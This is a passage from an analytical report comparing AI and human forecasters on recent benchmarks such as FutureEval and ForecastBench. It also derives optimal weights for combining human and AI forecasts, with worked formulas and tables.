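| GPT-4-Turbo, sensible | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, overconfident | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

Without the Bitcoin question, the sensible assistant reduced individual errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues decided on this comparison only after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than their planned analysis.

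The median forecasts matter more to an office that pools its analysts' answers. When the Bitcoin question is excluded, the overconfident assistant made the average person more accurate but nearly doubled the error of the group's median, from 0.15 to 0.28. The assistant probably saved people from wild guesses, which barely affect a median, but pushed many of them in the same wrong direction, which a median can't correct. An office that gives all its analysts the same assistant could therefore see every analyst's record improve while its combined forecast gets worse. With the Bitcoin question included, however, the overconfident assistant produced the best median. Schoenegger and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about group accuracy, and six questions are too few to support one.

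Unlike in SAGE, more skilled forecasters did not benefit more. The measure of skill was crude, based on a few short questions participants answered beforehand. An average person may also find it easier to use a model that explains its reasoning than to judge an ARIMA line on a chart.

The trial's most important limit for deciding who should settle a forecast is that it compared people who had different assistants, and didn't test whether people with an assistant beat the assistant alone. A person who copied a good model's forecasts would do much better than the control group while adding nothing to those forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues also warn that the human contribution may be temporary. They compare forecasting to chess, where they say a human partner made a key difference between about 1994 and 2004, and computers were much stronger than people after that.

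### Deferring, confirming and adding something

A pilot study on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money on events, did include the AI working alone. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Vivienne Ming reports on 77 students and other adults in Berkeley, California, who worked in teams of three but entered individual forecasts. Each team answered ten questions from a pool of 30 that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Thirty-five people had no AI, and 42 could use one of four language models. The newest was Gemini 3 Pro, and two others were small models with eight billion parameters.

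Ming sorted the 42 by how they had worked. "Automators" mostly adopted the model's answer, "Validators" used the model to check a guess they had already made, and "Cyborgs" went back and forth with it. In the notes, Ming describes the Cyborgs as exploring what might intervene or what the market might be missing while the model handled the parts that depended on data. The Brier scores below run from 0 to 1.

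| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Humans without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Automators | 24 | 0.104 |
| Validators | 9 | 0.317 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket price | – | 0.035 |

All 42 people had the final say on their own forecasts, but their scores ranged from close to the market price's to worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The Validators' result is the most worrying for an organisation that relies on human review, because they looked at the AI's answer, as a reviewer should, but apparently used it to become more certain of what they already thought.

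Ming's summary describes the Automators as matching the model, but their score was nearly twice as bad as the models' average. This is puzzling, because people who copy an answer should get the same score as its source. Perhaps the Automators asked the model poor questions or copied its answers less closely than Ming describes.

The three groups of AI users had an average score of about 0.136, weighted by group size. That is only slightly better than people without AI and much worse than AI without people. A fifty-fifty average of forecasts from the models and from people without AI would probably have done better, since it can score no worse than the mean of their separate scores, which is 0.101. Letting people use the AI as they pleased therefore seems to have lost much of its accuracy, although this calculation assumes that the random draw gave the people and the models about equally hard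 questions.

The nine Cyborgs are the only evidence in the pilot that a person with the final word can forecast better than the AI models. They beat each of the four models, but their advantage over the models' average was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.06). Because people worked in teams of three, the nine Cyborgs may have come from only a handful of independent discussions. Ming also assigned the labels after the event, so the pilot can't show that working like a Cyborg causes better forecasts. People who are good at forecasting with AI may also tend to work that way. She presents the results as preliminary and is preparing a larger study that will try to assign working styles rather than just observe them.

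An office would need to know in advance who its Cyborgs are. Reasoning tests predicted accuracy among people without AI but not among people with it. Higher scores on a questionnaire about perspective-taking, the tendency to consider other people's points of view, correlated modestly (0.32) with smaller errors. Ming also gave a separate group of 30 people a model that asked questions instead of giving answers, and almost all of them disliked using it. The share of Cyborgs rose from 21% to 30%, but people who would otherwise have copied the AI did no better than people without AI.

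### Combining forecasts from newer machines

Two other recent studies used a rule instead of a person to produce the final forecast. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde had people and 20 language models rank new ventures before the outcomes were known. The combined ranking of the best human and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.67 with the actual results, lower than the model's alone. The human's ranking was so much less accurate than the model's that adding it made the result worse. Every other combination they tried, including groups made up only of models, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

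That comparison puts averages at a disadvantage because it identifies the best model with hindsight. Someone choosing among 20 models beforehand might have picked a mediocre one, and an average protects against that mistake. The study also combined forecasts that people and models had made separately, and it leaves open whether working together would have helped.

*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) used a market to combine forecasts from researchers and software agents, who traded on whether published scientific findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chocolate Lobster, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a review whose first author uses a pseudonym, reports that the study had 97 human participants and 30 test findings, and that the mixed markets did at least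 as well as markets with only agents. Traders with more money have more weight in a market, and agents started with $500 while humans started with $25, so the organisers had given the agents much more influence before trading began. Although the study appeared in 2026, the markets ran in April 2023 with agents trained on 402 earlier replication results, so it too tested older machines.

The machines in all these trials were weaker than today's best forecasting agents. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports no statistically significant difference between the performance of a team of the ten best bots and that of ten professional forecasters. None of the trials measured whether people improved the forecasts of an agent that strong.

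A trial of whether the person should have the final word would need four forecasts for every question: the person's before seeing the AI's, the AI's own, the average of those two, and the person's after seeing the AI's. If the person's revised forecasts were less accurate than the average, the team would do better to record the person's first forecast and use a formula to combine it with the AI's.

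## How accurate AI forecasters are compared with the best humans

Two ongoing competitions compare AI forecasters with top humans on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Metaculus's FutureEval collects new forecasts from professionals for each comparison, but on only about a hundred questions at a time. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests AI systems on thousands of questions, but its superforecasters last took part in July 2024. In 2026, the leading AI systems were about level with the best humans in both competitions.

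Most earlier claims that AI systems match the best human forecasters came from backtests, in which a system forecasts events that have already happened and its developers try to hide the outcomes from it. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 Metaculus analyses and about 80 outside sources, treats these claims as inconclusive. For example, search engines sometimes misdate articles, so a system can read news published after the event it is supposed to predict. Live competitions avoid this problem because systems forecast events that haven't happened yet.

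### Bots against professional forecasters

Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, reports the results of FutureEval's spring 2026 season. Metaculus gave the same 99 questions to ten of its Pros and 173 bots. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots submitted theirs in the last 90 minutes of those three days, without seeing the Pros' answers. Metaculus chose ten bots for the bot team based on their results on other questions, so no bot could qualify through lucky answers on the shared ones. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

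The bot team's head-to-head score on a question is

100 × ln(*b* / *h*),

where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the outcome that occurred, and ln is the natural logarithm. Zero is a tie, and a negative score favours the Pros. Suppose the bots gave a ceasefire a 60% chance of holding and the Pros gave it 30%. If it held, the bots would score 100 × ln(0.60/0.30), or about +69. If it collapsed, the relevant probabilities would be 40% and 70%, and the bots would score about −56.

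The table shows the average score for each season, including the summer 2026 result from Wilson. The last column converts each average into the proportion by which the bots' probability for the actual outcome typically fell short of the Pros'.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% |
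| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 | 0.3% |

The summer interval is an estimate from Wilson's p-value of 0.935, which means that if the two teams were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 93% of the time. The teams may still differ, since the interval includes a moderate lead for either side, but it excludes anything close to the 18% shortfall of a year earlier.

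The Pros were more accurate on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, so the average was close to zero. Metaculus reports that the bots averaged −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on numeric ones. There were only nine multiple-choice questions, so these differences could easily be noise. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed by at least 14 points on all three types.

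Only a few bots are this good. A team of all 274 bots in the summer season scored −12.08, about as far behind the Pros as the ten best bots had been in 2024. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, but larger teams did worse. The median of a large pool reflects the typical bot, which is much less accurate than the best ones. An office that wants a strong AI forecast should therefore select a few proven systems instead of averaging all the available ones.

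An ordinary chatbot may not forecast as well as the leading AI systems. Metaculus runs dozens of bots that give different language models the same simple prompt, and the best of them placed 18th in spring, the first season in which none reached the top ten. The leading systems add more elaborate research and combine several forecasts. They need not come from large companies, since hobbyists built seven of the spring top ten. In November, Alexander (2026) estimated in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised systems.

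### ForecastBench and the parity finding

Each ForecastBench round has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. Software generates the dataset questions from regularly updated sources such as Yahoo Finance, Wikipedia and ACLED, a database of armed conflict. The market questions come from forecasting platforms, including Polymarket and Metaculus. A dataset question might be whether a country will have more battles next month than usual, while a market question might be whether its government will sign a ceasefire.

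In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems had probably become as accurate as superforecasters. Cassi AI's system led the main leaderboard. A one-sided test of whether its accuracy differed from the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41, which is consistent with equal accuracy. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

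Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute considers this significant because market questions often require judgment about novel events, while dataset questions reward looking up figures and working out base rates, which language models do well. AI had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 submissions ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard of only dataset questions.

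Preliminary rankings can change quickly. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March 2026, but three had fallen below them by mid-April. The institute's stability analysis suggests the July results are robust, although it describes the evidence as fitting parity better than AI superiority.

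### Objections to the comparison

Good Judgment disputes the finding, mainly because the AI systems keep improving while the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. The institute agrees that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. It adjusts for the difficulty of the questions, but the humans and the AI systems still answered different ones. On market questions, the adjustment compares each forecaster with the market price on the same question. This helps, but if prediction markets have become more accurate since 2024, the humans were measured against a less accurate benchmark than the AI systems were.

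FutureEval is the best reply to this objection because its Pros and bots answer the same new questions. When Good Judgment criticised ForecastBench in July, it praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark up to date and cited the Pros' large lead. The spring and summer results, published later, no longer show a large lead. Pros are not superforecasters, though, so a new superforecaster round would be more direct evidence. The institute planned one for fall 2026 but had published no results from it by early December.

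Good Judgment says the 2024 scores understate what superforecasters can do, because the forecasters worked largely alone, under severe time pressure, and hardly updated their forecasts. Each question also had about eight forecasters on average, while the company normally uses at least 16, who can discuss the question and revise their answers as news arrives.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* made nearly the opposite complaint, that the benchmark compared a single language model with the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. This applies less to Cassi's system, which pools several models. FutureEval again comes closer to a fair comparison, with ten Pros who could talk to one another against ten bots. But its questions close after three days, so it doesn't measure how well forecasters update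 over several months, which could matter a great deal to the ministry with a 90-day ceasefire question.

The top entry on a long leaderboard has also usually had some luck. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* warned that with enough attempts, some AI would eventually pass the human score by chance. Cassi's true accuracy is therefore probably a little worse than its score suggests. Luck is less likely to explain the broader pattern, in which systems from several developers are close to the superforecasters and AI and human forecasters are also nearly equal in a separate competition.

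The choice of questions is harder to defend. Good Judgment notes that ForecastBench's sample market questions include whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. People can answer both largely from existing data. The company says its clients more often ask about new geopolitical situations with little data, and neither competition has shown that AI matches top humans on questions of that kind.

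### How much the market price contributes

Forecasters on ForecastBench's market questions can see a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. The superforecasters also saw these prices in 2024, and one wrote that a market's 36% seemed about right. Anyone could submit the price unchanged, and some AI systems come close to doing so. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, and they matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

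In August 2026, Dominus tested how many forecasters were more accurate than the market price (*The Copier Line*, 2026). Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for multiple tests. The test was demanding because it used the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was more recent than the price the forecasters saw. But even copying the older price would have matched or beaten 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard.

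Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to clearly beating the market. Each scored better than the market in a separate test, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus thinks it is fair to judge these two without the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830, compared with 0.1003 for the market. That is a sizeable advantage, but the sample is small.

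The market also makes the change in 2026 easier to interpret. ForecastBench reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √(adjusted Brier score)). Answering 50% to every question gives an index of 50, and 100 is perfect.

| Market questions | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' 2024 median | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Leading AI system | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Market price on the due date | 76.3 | 72.3 |

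The superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points, although they had made no new forecasts, because the questions in the pool had become harder for the market to predict. Comparing forecasters with the market in the same month is more informative. In April, the leading AI was slightly less accurate than the market. By August, Cassi's system beat the market's accuracy by slightly more than the superforecasters did.

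This matters for an office that already follows prediction markets, because AI and superforecasters may tie when both start from the same market price and add little information to it. Averaging their forecasts would then help less. On half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price is also within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little for any forecaster to add.

The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the AI only matched the market, and cited market-based trackers to explain some of its forecasts. The superforecasters did better. In September 2025, for example, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance when the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90%. The cut happened, but a 92% forecast would have had a Brier score of only 0.0064, so their certainty improved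 their score very little. The test was also a backtest, and the Federal Reserve makes only about eight such decisions a year.

### Individuals, teams and markets

Whether AI has caught up with "the best humans" depends on which humans are compared. In spring 2026, nine of the ten Pros individually beat every individual bot, even though the two teams were nearly level. By summer, only four of the ten did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. The Pros may have compared better individually than as a team partly because they could read one another's forecasts, so each forecast already included some of the team's knowledge. The bots worked separately, so they had more to gain when Metaculus combined their forecasts.

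Individual bots have also done well in open competition. In August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the unfinished summer Metaculus Cup (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, but he describes these results as more like exhibition matches than strict tests. Entrants answer different numbers of questions, and with so many competitors, a single season is weak evidence of who is best.

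Prediction markets are a different benchmark from the best human forecasters, partly because AI systems now trade on them and help set the prices. According to Astral Codex Ten, a start-up founder said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the betting exchange Kalshi in seven months, though that may not be true. Beating the market also doesn't necessarily mean beating the best humans. A week before the 2026 US Senate election in Kansas, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave the eventual winner a 52% chance, while Polymarket gave him 38%. Polymarket reached 53% by the day before the vote.

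Top human forecasters now use AI to find information and check their analysis. De Neufville says an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. A team of Pros is probably already a hybrid to some extent, so FutureEval compares bots with skilled people who may have AI help. Nobody has measured how much that help contributes. If it contributes a lot, the Pros' own knowledge accounts for less of their tie with the bots than it appears from the scores.

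But most offices don't employ Pros. By October 2025, the public's median forecast ranked 22nd on ForecastBench, down from second a year earlier. If AI is as accurate as the best humans, it is probably more accurate than a ministry's analysts who have no record of exceptional accuracy.

### The range of accuracy ratios

The ratio of the human Brier score to the AI's is useful for comparing these results. A ratio of 1 means equal accuracy, and a ratio above 1 means the AI is more accurate.

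On ForecastBench's market questions, the August index values imply Brier scores of about 0.060 for the superforecasters and 0.055 for Cassi's system. The ratio of the superforecasters' score to the AI's is 1.09, with a rough 95% range of 0.7 to 1.7 when the uncertainty Dominus reports for each side is combined. The same calculation for the leading AI in April gave a ratio of 0.66.

FutureEval's logarithmic scores have to be converted to Brier scores. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the Pros 0.13 Brier points ahead of someone who always answers 50%, which implies a Brier score of about 0.12. A team that gave every actual outcome a 65% chance would get about the same score. If a rival team's probabilities were lower by the proportions in the FutureEval results, the ratios between the two teams' Brier scores would be as follows.

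| Questions | Human side | Human error ÷ AI error | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, dataset | Superforecasters' 2024 median | Above 1 for the leaders | – |
| ForecastBench, market | Superforecasters' 2024 median | 1.09 | 0.7 to 1.7 |
| FutureEval, yes-or-no, spring 2026 | Team of ten Pros | 0.91 | – |
| FutureEval, all types, summer 2026 | Team of ten Pros | 0.99 | 0.8 to 1.3 |

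The conversion works less well for numeric and multiple-choice questions, but the spring scores suggest a ratio somewhat above 1 for numeric questions and below 1 for multiple-choice questions. For short-range questions, an office using one of the best AI systems alongside top humans can reasonably start from a ratio between 0.9 and 1.1, which meets the fifty-fifty rule's condition of similar accuracy. If the office used a median of all 274 bots, the ratio would be about 0.7. No comparable figure exists for long-range questions about rare events.

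### Whether AI will level off or pull ahead

The bots improved by one point between spring and summer 2026, but the change was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.784). It is as consistent with a plateau as with steady progress hidden by noise.

Past predictions have mostly been too cautious. A trend line from October 2025 projected parity on ForecastBench in November 2026, about four months later than the institute's announcement. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. AI has drawn level with the baseline sooner than those dates suggest, but it has not yet beaten it by a statistically clear margin. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters and the public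 underestimated the last 18 months of AI progress more than other groups did.

The main argument that AI forecasters will plateau at about the human level, or slightly above it, is that top humans may already be close to the limit of what anyone can predict. Daniel Reeves, who makes this argument, co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues. The remaining errors may come from chance events that no forecaster, human or AI, could foresee.

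Astral Codex Ten answers that sports leagues deliberately make results hard to predict, for example by capping salaries so that teams are evenly matched. In the sports data, markets were only 0.04 Brier points better than guessing 50%. The Pros' advantage of 0.13 on Metaculus's mostly political questions is more than three times as large, so the limit in sports doesn't apply to those questions. The post gives about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass top humans.

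Even a clearly superior AI might usually be only a few percentage points closer to the truth than strong human forecasters. The post makes three back-of-the-envelope estimates of the ceiling, assuming that AI gains as much over humans as markets gained over simple models, as an elite forecasting team gained over ordinary superforecasters, or as chess computers gained over human champions. If a market of strong forecasters gave a 50% chance to an event that later happened, the AI would on average have given it 54%, 56% or 62%, respectively.

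Today's systems also have room to improve. De Neufville notes that they can't read some web pages that people can, and that they are sometimes overconfident or apply probability incorrectly. Developers can probably fix the web page problem quickly. Alexander is less sure that AI's success will extend to unusual types of question, such as conditional forecasts of how one event would change the chance of another. AI seems more likely to pull ahead of the best humans than to level off, at least on ordinary short-range questions.

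It may take more than two years to confirm this when it happens. If scores vary as much from question to question as they did in spring 2026, an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point lead would require about 650 shared questions, and there are roughly a hundred questions a season and three seasons a year. An office that waits for a statistically significant difference before changing its weights could be using the wrong ones throughout.

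## How the best weights shift as the AI improves

The most accurate weights for a hybrid forecast depend on how accurate the AI is compared with the human, and on how correlated their errors are, meaning how much the two miss in the same direction on the same questions. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger (1969) showed how to work out weights for two forecasts from their past errors. They found that a combination of two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone. Their method treats the two sources alike, so it works equally well when one is a person and the other an AI.

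### Deriving the best weight

A forecast's error is the forecast minus the outcome. If the human forecast has weight *h* and the AI forecast has weight 1 − *h*, the combined error is *h* times the human's error plus (1 − *h*) times the AI's.

Let *r* be the AI's root-mean-square error (the square root of its average squared error) divided by the human's, and let *c* be the error correlation. If the human's mean squared error counts as 1, the combined forecast's is

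*h*² + (1 − *h*)²*r*² + 2*h*(1 − *h*)*cr*.

The first two terms come from each source's own errors, and the third comes from their overlap. This expression is smallest where its slope with respect to *h* is zero, which gives

*h* = (*r*² − *cr*) / (1 + *r*² − 2*cr*).

The formula assumes that neither source is biased. It also works for biased forecasts if *c* is the average product of the two errors divided by the product of their root-mean-square errors.

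When the human and the AI are equally accurate, *r* is 1 and the formula becomes (1 − *c*)/(2 − 2*c*), which is one half for every correlation below 1. The fifty-fifty rule therefore gives the best weights in this case, whether their mistakes are very different or nearly the same.

The more correlated the human's and the AI's errors are, the faster the best weights shift toward the AI once it becomes more accurate than the human. When the two are equally accurate, each gets half the weight. Cutting the AI's typical error by 1% from that point moves about one percentage point of weight from the human to the AI if the correlation is 0.5, and about ten if it is 0.95.

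The table assumes a correlation of 0.5. The middle columns give mean squared errors, scaled so that the human's is 1. The last column applies the best weights to a human forecast of 30% and an AI forecast of 60%.

| AI's typical error ÷ human's (*r*) | Best human weight | Error with best weights | Error with fifty-fifty | Error of AI alone | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 45% |
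| 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.571 | 0.610 | 0.640 | 51% |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.355 | 0.490 | 0.360 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.438 | 0.250 | 60% |

When the AI's typical error is 80% of the human's, including the human's forecast still improves accuracy usefully, and even an equal average beats the AI alone. At 60%, including the human's forecast at the best weights reduces mean squared error by only about 1%, and an equal average is much less accurate than the AI alone.

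These shifts can change what a ministry does. With forecasts of 30% and 60%, the ministry sends ceasefire monitors under its rule only if the AI has at least two thirds of the weight. With a correlation of 0.5, the AI's best weight reaches two thirds when its typical error falls to about 84% of the human's.

### When the human weight reaches zero

The numerator of the formula is *r*(*r* − *c*), so the best human weight is zero when *r* equals *c*. The disagreement between the two forecasts then can't be used to predict the AI's error. For example, when the human's forecast is higher than the AI's, the AI is no more likely than usual to be too low. The human may still be a good forecaster, but has no complementary value.

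If *r* falls below *c*, the formula gives the human a negative weight. For example, if the AI's error is 40% the size of the human's (*r* = 0.4) and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 (*c* = 0.5), the human's weight is −0.05. A human forecast of 30% and an AI forecast of 60% then combine to about 62%. The formula moves the AI's forecast away from the human's because the human tends to make the same mistakes as the AI, but larger.

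Few officials would want to defend a forecast that uses a negative weight, and there is also a statistical reason to avoid one. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* that negative weights arise when errors are highly correlated, which is also when the best weight is hardest to estimate. Keeping weights between 0 and 1 introduces a small bias but makes them much more stable. In the example, using zero instead of −0.05 raises the mean squared error by only about 1%.

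The fifty-fifty rule stops being useful well before the best human weight reaches zero. Its mean squared error is (1 + *r*² + 2*cr*)/4, while that of the AI alone is *r*². The average therefore wins only if 3*r*² − 2*cr* − 1 is positive, which means

*r* > (*c* + √(*c*² + 3))/3.

For a correlation of 0.5, the threshold is 0.77. For both thresholds, the next table shows how much lower the AI's mean squared error has to be than the human's.

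| Error correlation | AI alone beats fifty-fifty when its error is lower by | Best human weight reaches zero when AI's error is lower by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | Never |
| 0.5 | 41% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 19% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 19% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 10% |

A human forecast can therefore lose all its weight either because the AI becomes much more accurate or because the two start making the same mistakes. An office can do little about the AI's accuracy but has some control over shared mistakes. When Tiwari and colleagues let a language model see a market or crowd forecast before making its own, the amount it could improve that forecast fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072 Brier points. People who see the AI's forecast first may likewise have less to add to it.

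A weaker forecaster can be worth keeping if it has a low correlation with the others. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among several language models. The best mix used four models. Grok 4 was the third most accurate alone, but it was the hardest to replace because it had a low correlation with the others.

The same calculation can compare the benefit of adding a human with that of adding a second AI. Suppose the human's typical error is 20% larger than the first AI's, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The second AI is as accurate as the first, but their errors have a correlation of 0.8. With the best weights, adding the human cuts the first AI's mean squared error by 13%, and adding the second AI cuts it by 10%, so the human helps more despite being less accurate.

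Methods that ignore the correlation between human and AI errors give the human too much weight as the AI improves. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that Bates and Granger suggested weighting forecasts in inverse proportion to their past squared errors, because correlations are hard to estimate. That gives the human a weight of *r*²/(1 + *r*²), where *r* is the AI's typical error divided by the human's. This weight never reaches zero. If the AI's typical error is half the human's, the human gets 20% of the weight. In that case, if the true correlation is 0.5, the human's weight should be zero, and using 20% makes the combined forecast's mean squared error 12% higher than the AI's own.

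Some rules for combining forecasts treat agreement between the human and the AI as new evidence. Suppose an AI gives a ceasefire an 80% chance of holding, or odds of 4 to 1, and an analyst who is right 80% of the time also expects it to hold. A rule that assumes the two are independent multiplies their odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the AI has already used everything the analyst knows, the combined forecast should stay at about 80%. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove that a rule of this kind becomes increasingly miscalibrated as the AI approaches the best possible predictor. They found the same pattern in experiments with people's classifications of images.

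### The cost of using the wrong weight

The combined error can also be written as the AI's error plus *h* times the disagreement, meaning the human forecast minus the AI's. Its average square is a quadratic in *h*, and the coefficient of *h*² is the mean squared disagreement. The accuracy lost by using any other weight is therefore

(weight used − best weight)² × mean squared disagreement.

Tiwari and colleagues derive the same quadratic for a language model that adjusts an existing forecast. Small mistakes in the weights rarely matter because the loss grows with the square of the error in the weight. If the human and AI forecasts typically differ by ten percentage points, the mean squared disagreement is 0.01. Using a human weight of 0.5 when the best weight is 0.4 then raises the Brier score by 0.0001. Using 0.5 when the best weight is zero raises it by 0.0025, which is 25 times as much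 but only about 2% of a Brier score of 0.12.

The quadratic also simplifies the fifty-fifty threshold. Equal weights beat the AI alone whenever the best human weight is above one quarter, because one half is then closer to the best weight than zero is.

A few questions can account for most of the expected loss from a wrong weight. Suppose the human and the AI are 5 points apart on 90 questions and 30 points apart on another ten. Those ten contribute 80% of the total squared disagreement, and so 80% of the expected loss if the same weight is best for both groups. An office checking whether its weights are good enough should therefore look closely at questions like the ceasefire, where the forecasts are far apart, even if its average score looks fine.

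### Yes-or-no questions and shared luck

On yes-or-no questions, the measured errors of the human and the AI are usually highly correlated, even when the two think differently, because the outcome is either 0 or 1 and both probabilities miss it in the same direction. Suppose a ceasefire has a 70% chance of holding, and the human forecasts 65% and the AI 75%. Both forecasts will be too low if the ceasefire holds (by 35 and 25 points) and too high if it collapses (by 65 and 75 points).

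In *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, Elliott (2011) splits each forecaster's error into a shared part that no forecaster could have predicted and a part specific to that forecaster. As the shared part grows, the measured correlation between forecasters' errors approaches 1, but Elliott proves that the best weights stay the same.

Suppose luck contributes 0.10 to everyone's Brier score. The human's forecasts are typically ten percentage points from the true chance, the AI's are typically five, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The human's Brier score is 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11, and the AI's is 0.10 + 0.0025 = 0.1025. The AI is twice as close to the true chance, but its score is only 7% better. Measuring errors against outcomes instead of true chances raises both the error ratio *r* and the correlation *c* from 0.5 to about 0.965. They remain equal, so the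 best human weight is still zero.

This is why a small advantage in Brier score can justify a large change in weights. At a measured correlation of 0.95, the human weight reaches zero when the AI's root-mean-square error is 95% of the human's, which means a Brier score about 10% better (0.95² ≈ 0.90). Recent competitions between top humans and leading AI systems are consistent with a ratio of human to AI Brier scores anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1. At a correlation of 0.95, the best human weight would be about 1 if the ratio is 0.9 and 0.03 if it is 1.1. At a correlation of 0.8, those weights would be 0.63 and 0.38.

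An office can avoid estimating the correlation by using the mean squared disagreement instead. Rearranging the formula gives

*h* = ½ − (human Brier score − AI Brier score) / (2 × mean squared disagreement).

Luck adds the same amount to both Brier scores, so it cancels out of the difference between them. It doesn't affect the disagreement, which depends only on the two forecasts. The best human weight reaches zero when the AI's lead in Brier points equals the mean squared disagreement. The table gives the best human weight for several cases, with negative weights set to zero.

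| AI's lead in Brier points | Forecasts typically 10 points apart | 15 points apart | 20 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 0.010 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 0.020 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

An office can measure how much its human and AI forecasts disagree before any of its questions resolve. It needs outcomes only to estimate the AI's lead in accuracy. If the human and AI forecasts grow closer, the same lead justifies shifting more weight to the AI.

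Published results for an AI forecasting system and prediction markets fit this pattern. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compared the system with market prices, which mostly reflect human traders, on two sets of questions and calculated the weights that would have minimised the combined forecast's Brier score. On ForecastBench's market questions, the AI scored 0.075 and the market 0.097, and the best weight for the AI was 0.87 (confidence interval 0.42 to 1.00). On a harder set from heavily traded markets, the AI scored 0.126 and the market 0.111, and the best weight for the AI was 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47). An error correlation of about 0.82 would account for both weights, but the intervals are wide, so this is only a rough check.

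The AI improved the combined forecast even on the harder set, where it was the less accurate source. With each question's weights fitted to the other questions, the combination scored 0.106, better than either source alone. On ForecastBench, the same method scored 0.079, worse than the AI's 0.075. Even the best weights there would have improved on the AI's score by less than 0.001, so small errors in estimating them were enough to cancel the gain.

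Elliott found the same problem in a simulation with three forecasters, one far more accurate than the other two. The best weights were 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. When the random part of the outcome was small, equal weights had a mean squared error 26% higher than weights estimated from past errors. When the standard deviation of the random part was three times as large, the difference was only 2%, and with still more randomness, equal weights did slightly better. The estimated weights averaged about 0.75 for the best forecaster throughout, so weights can be lopsided without noticeably improving the score.

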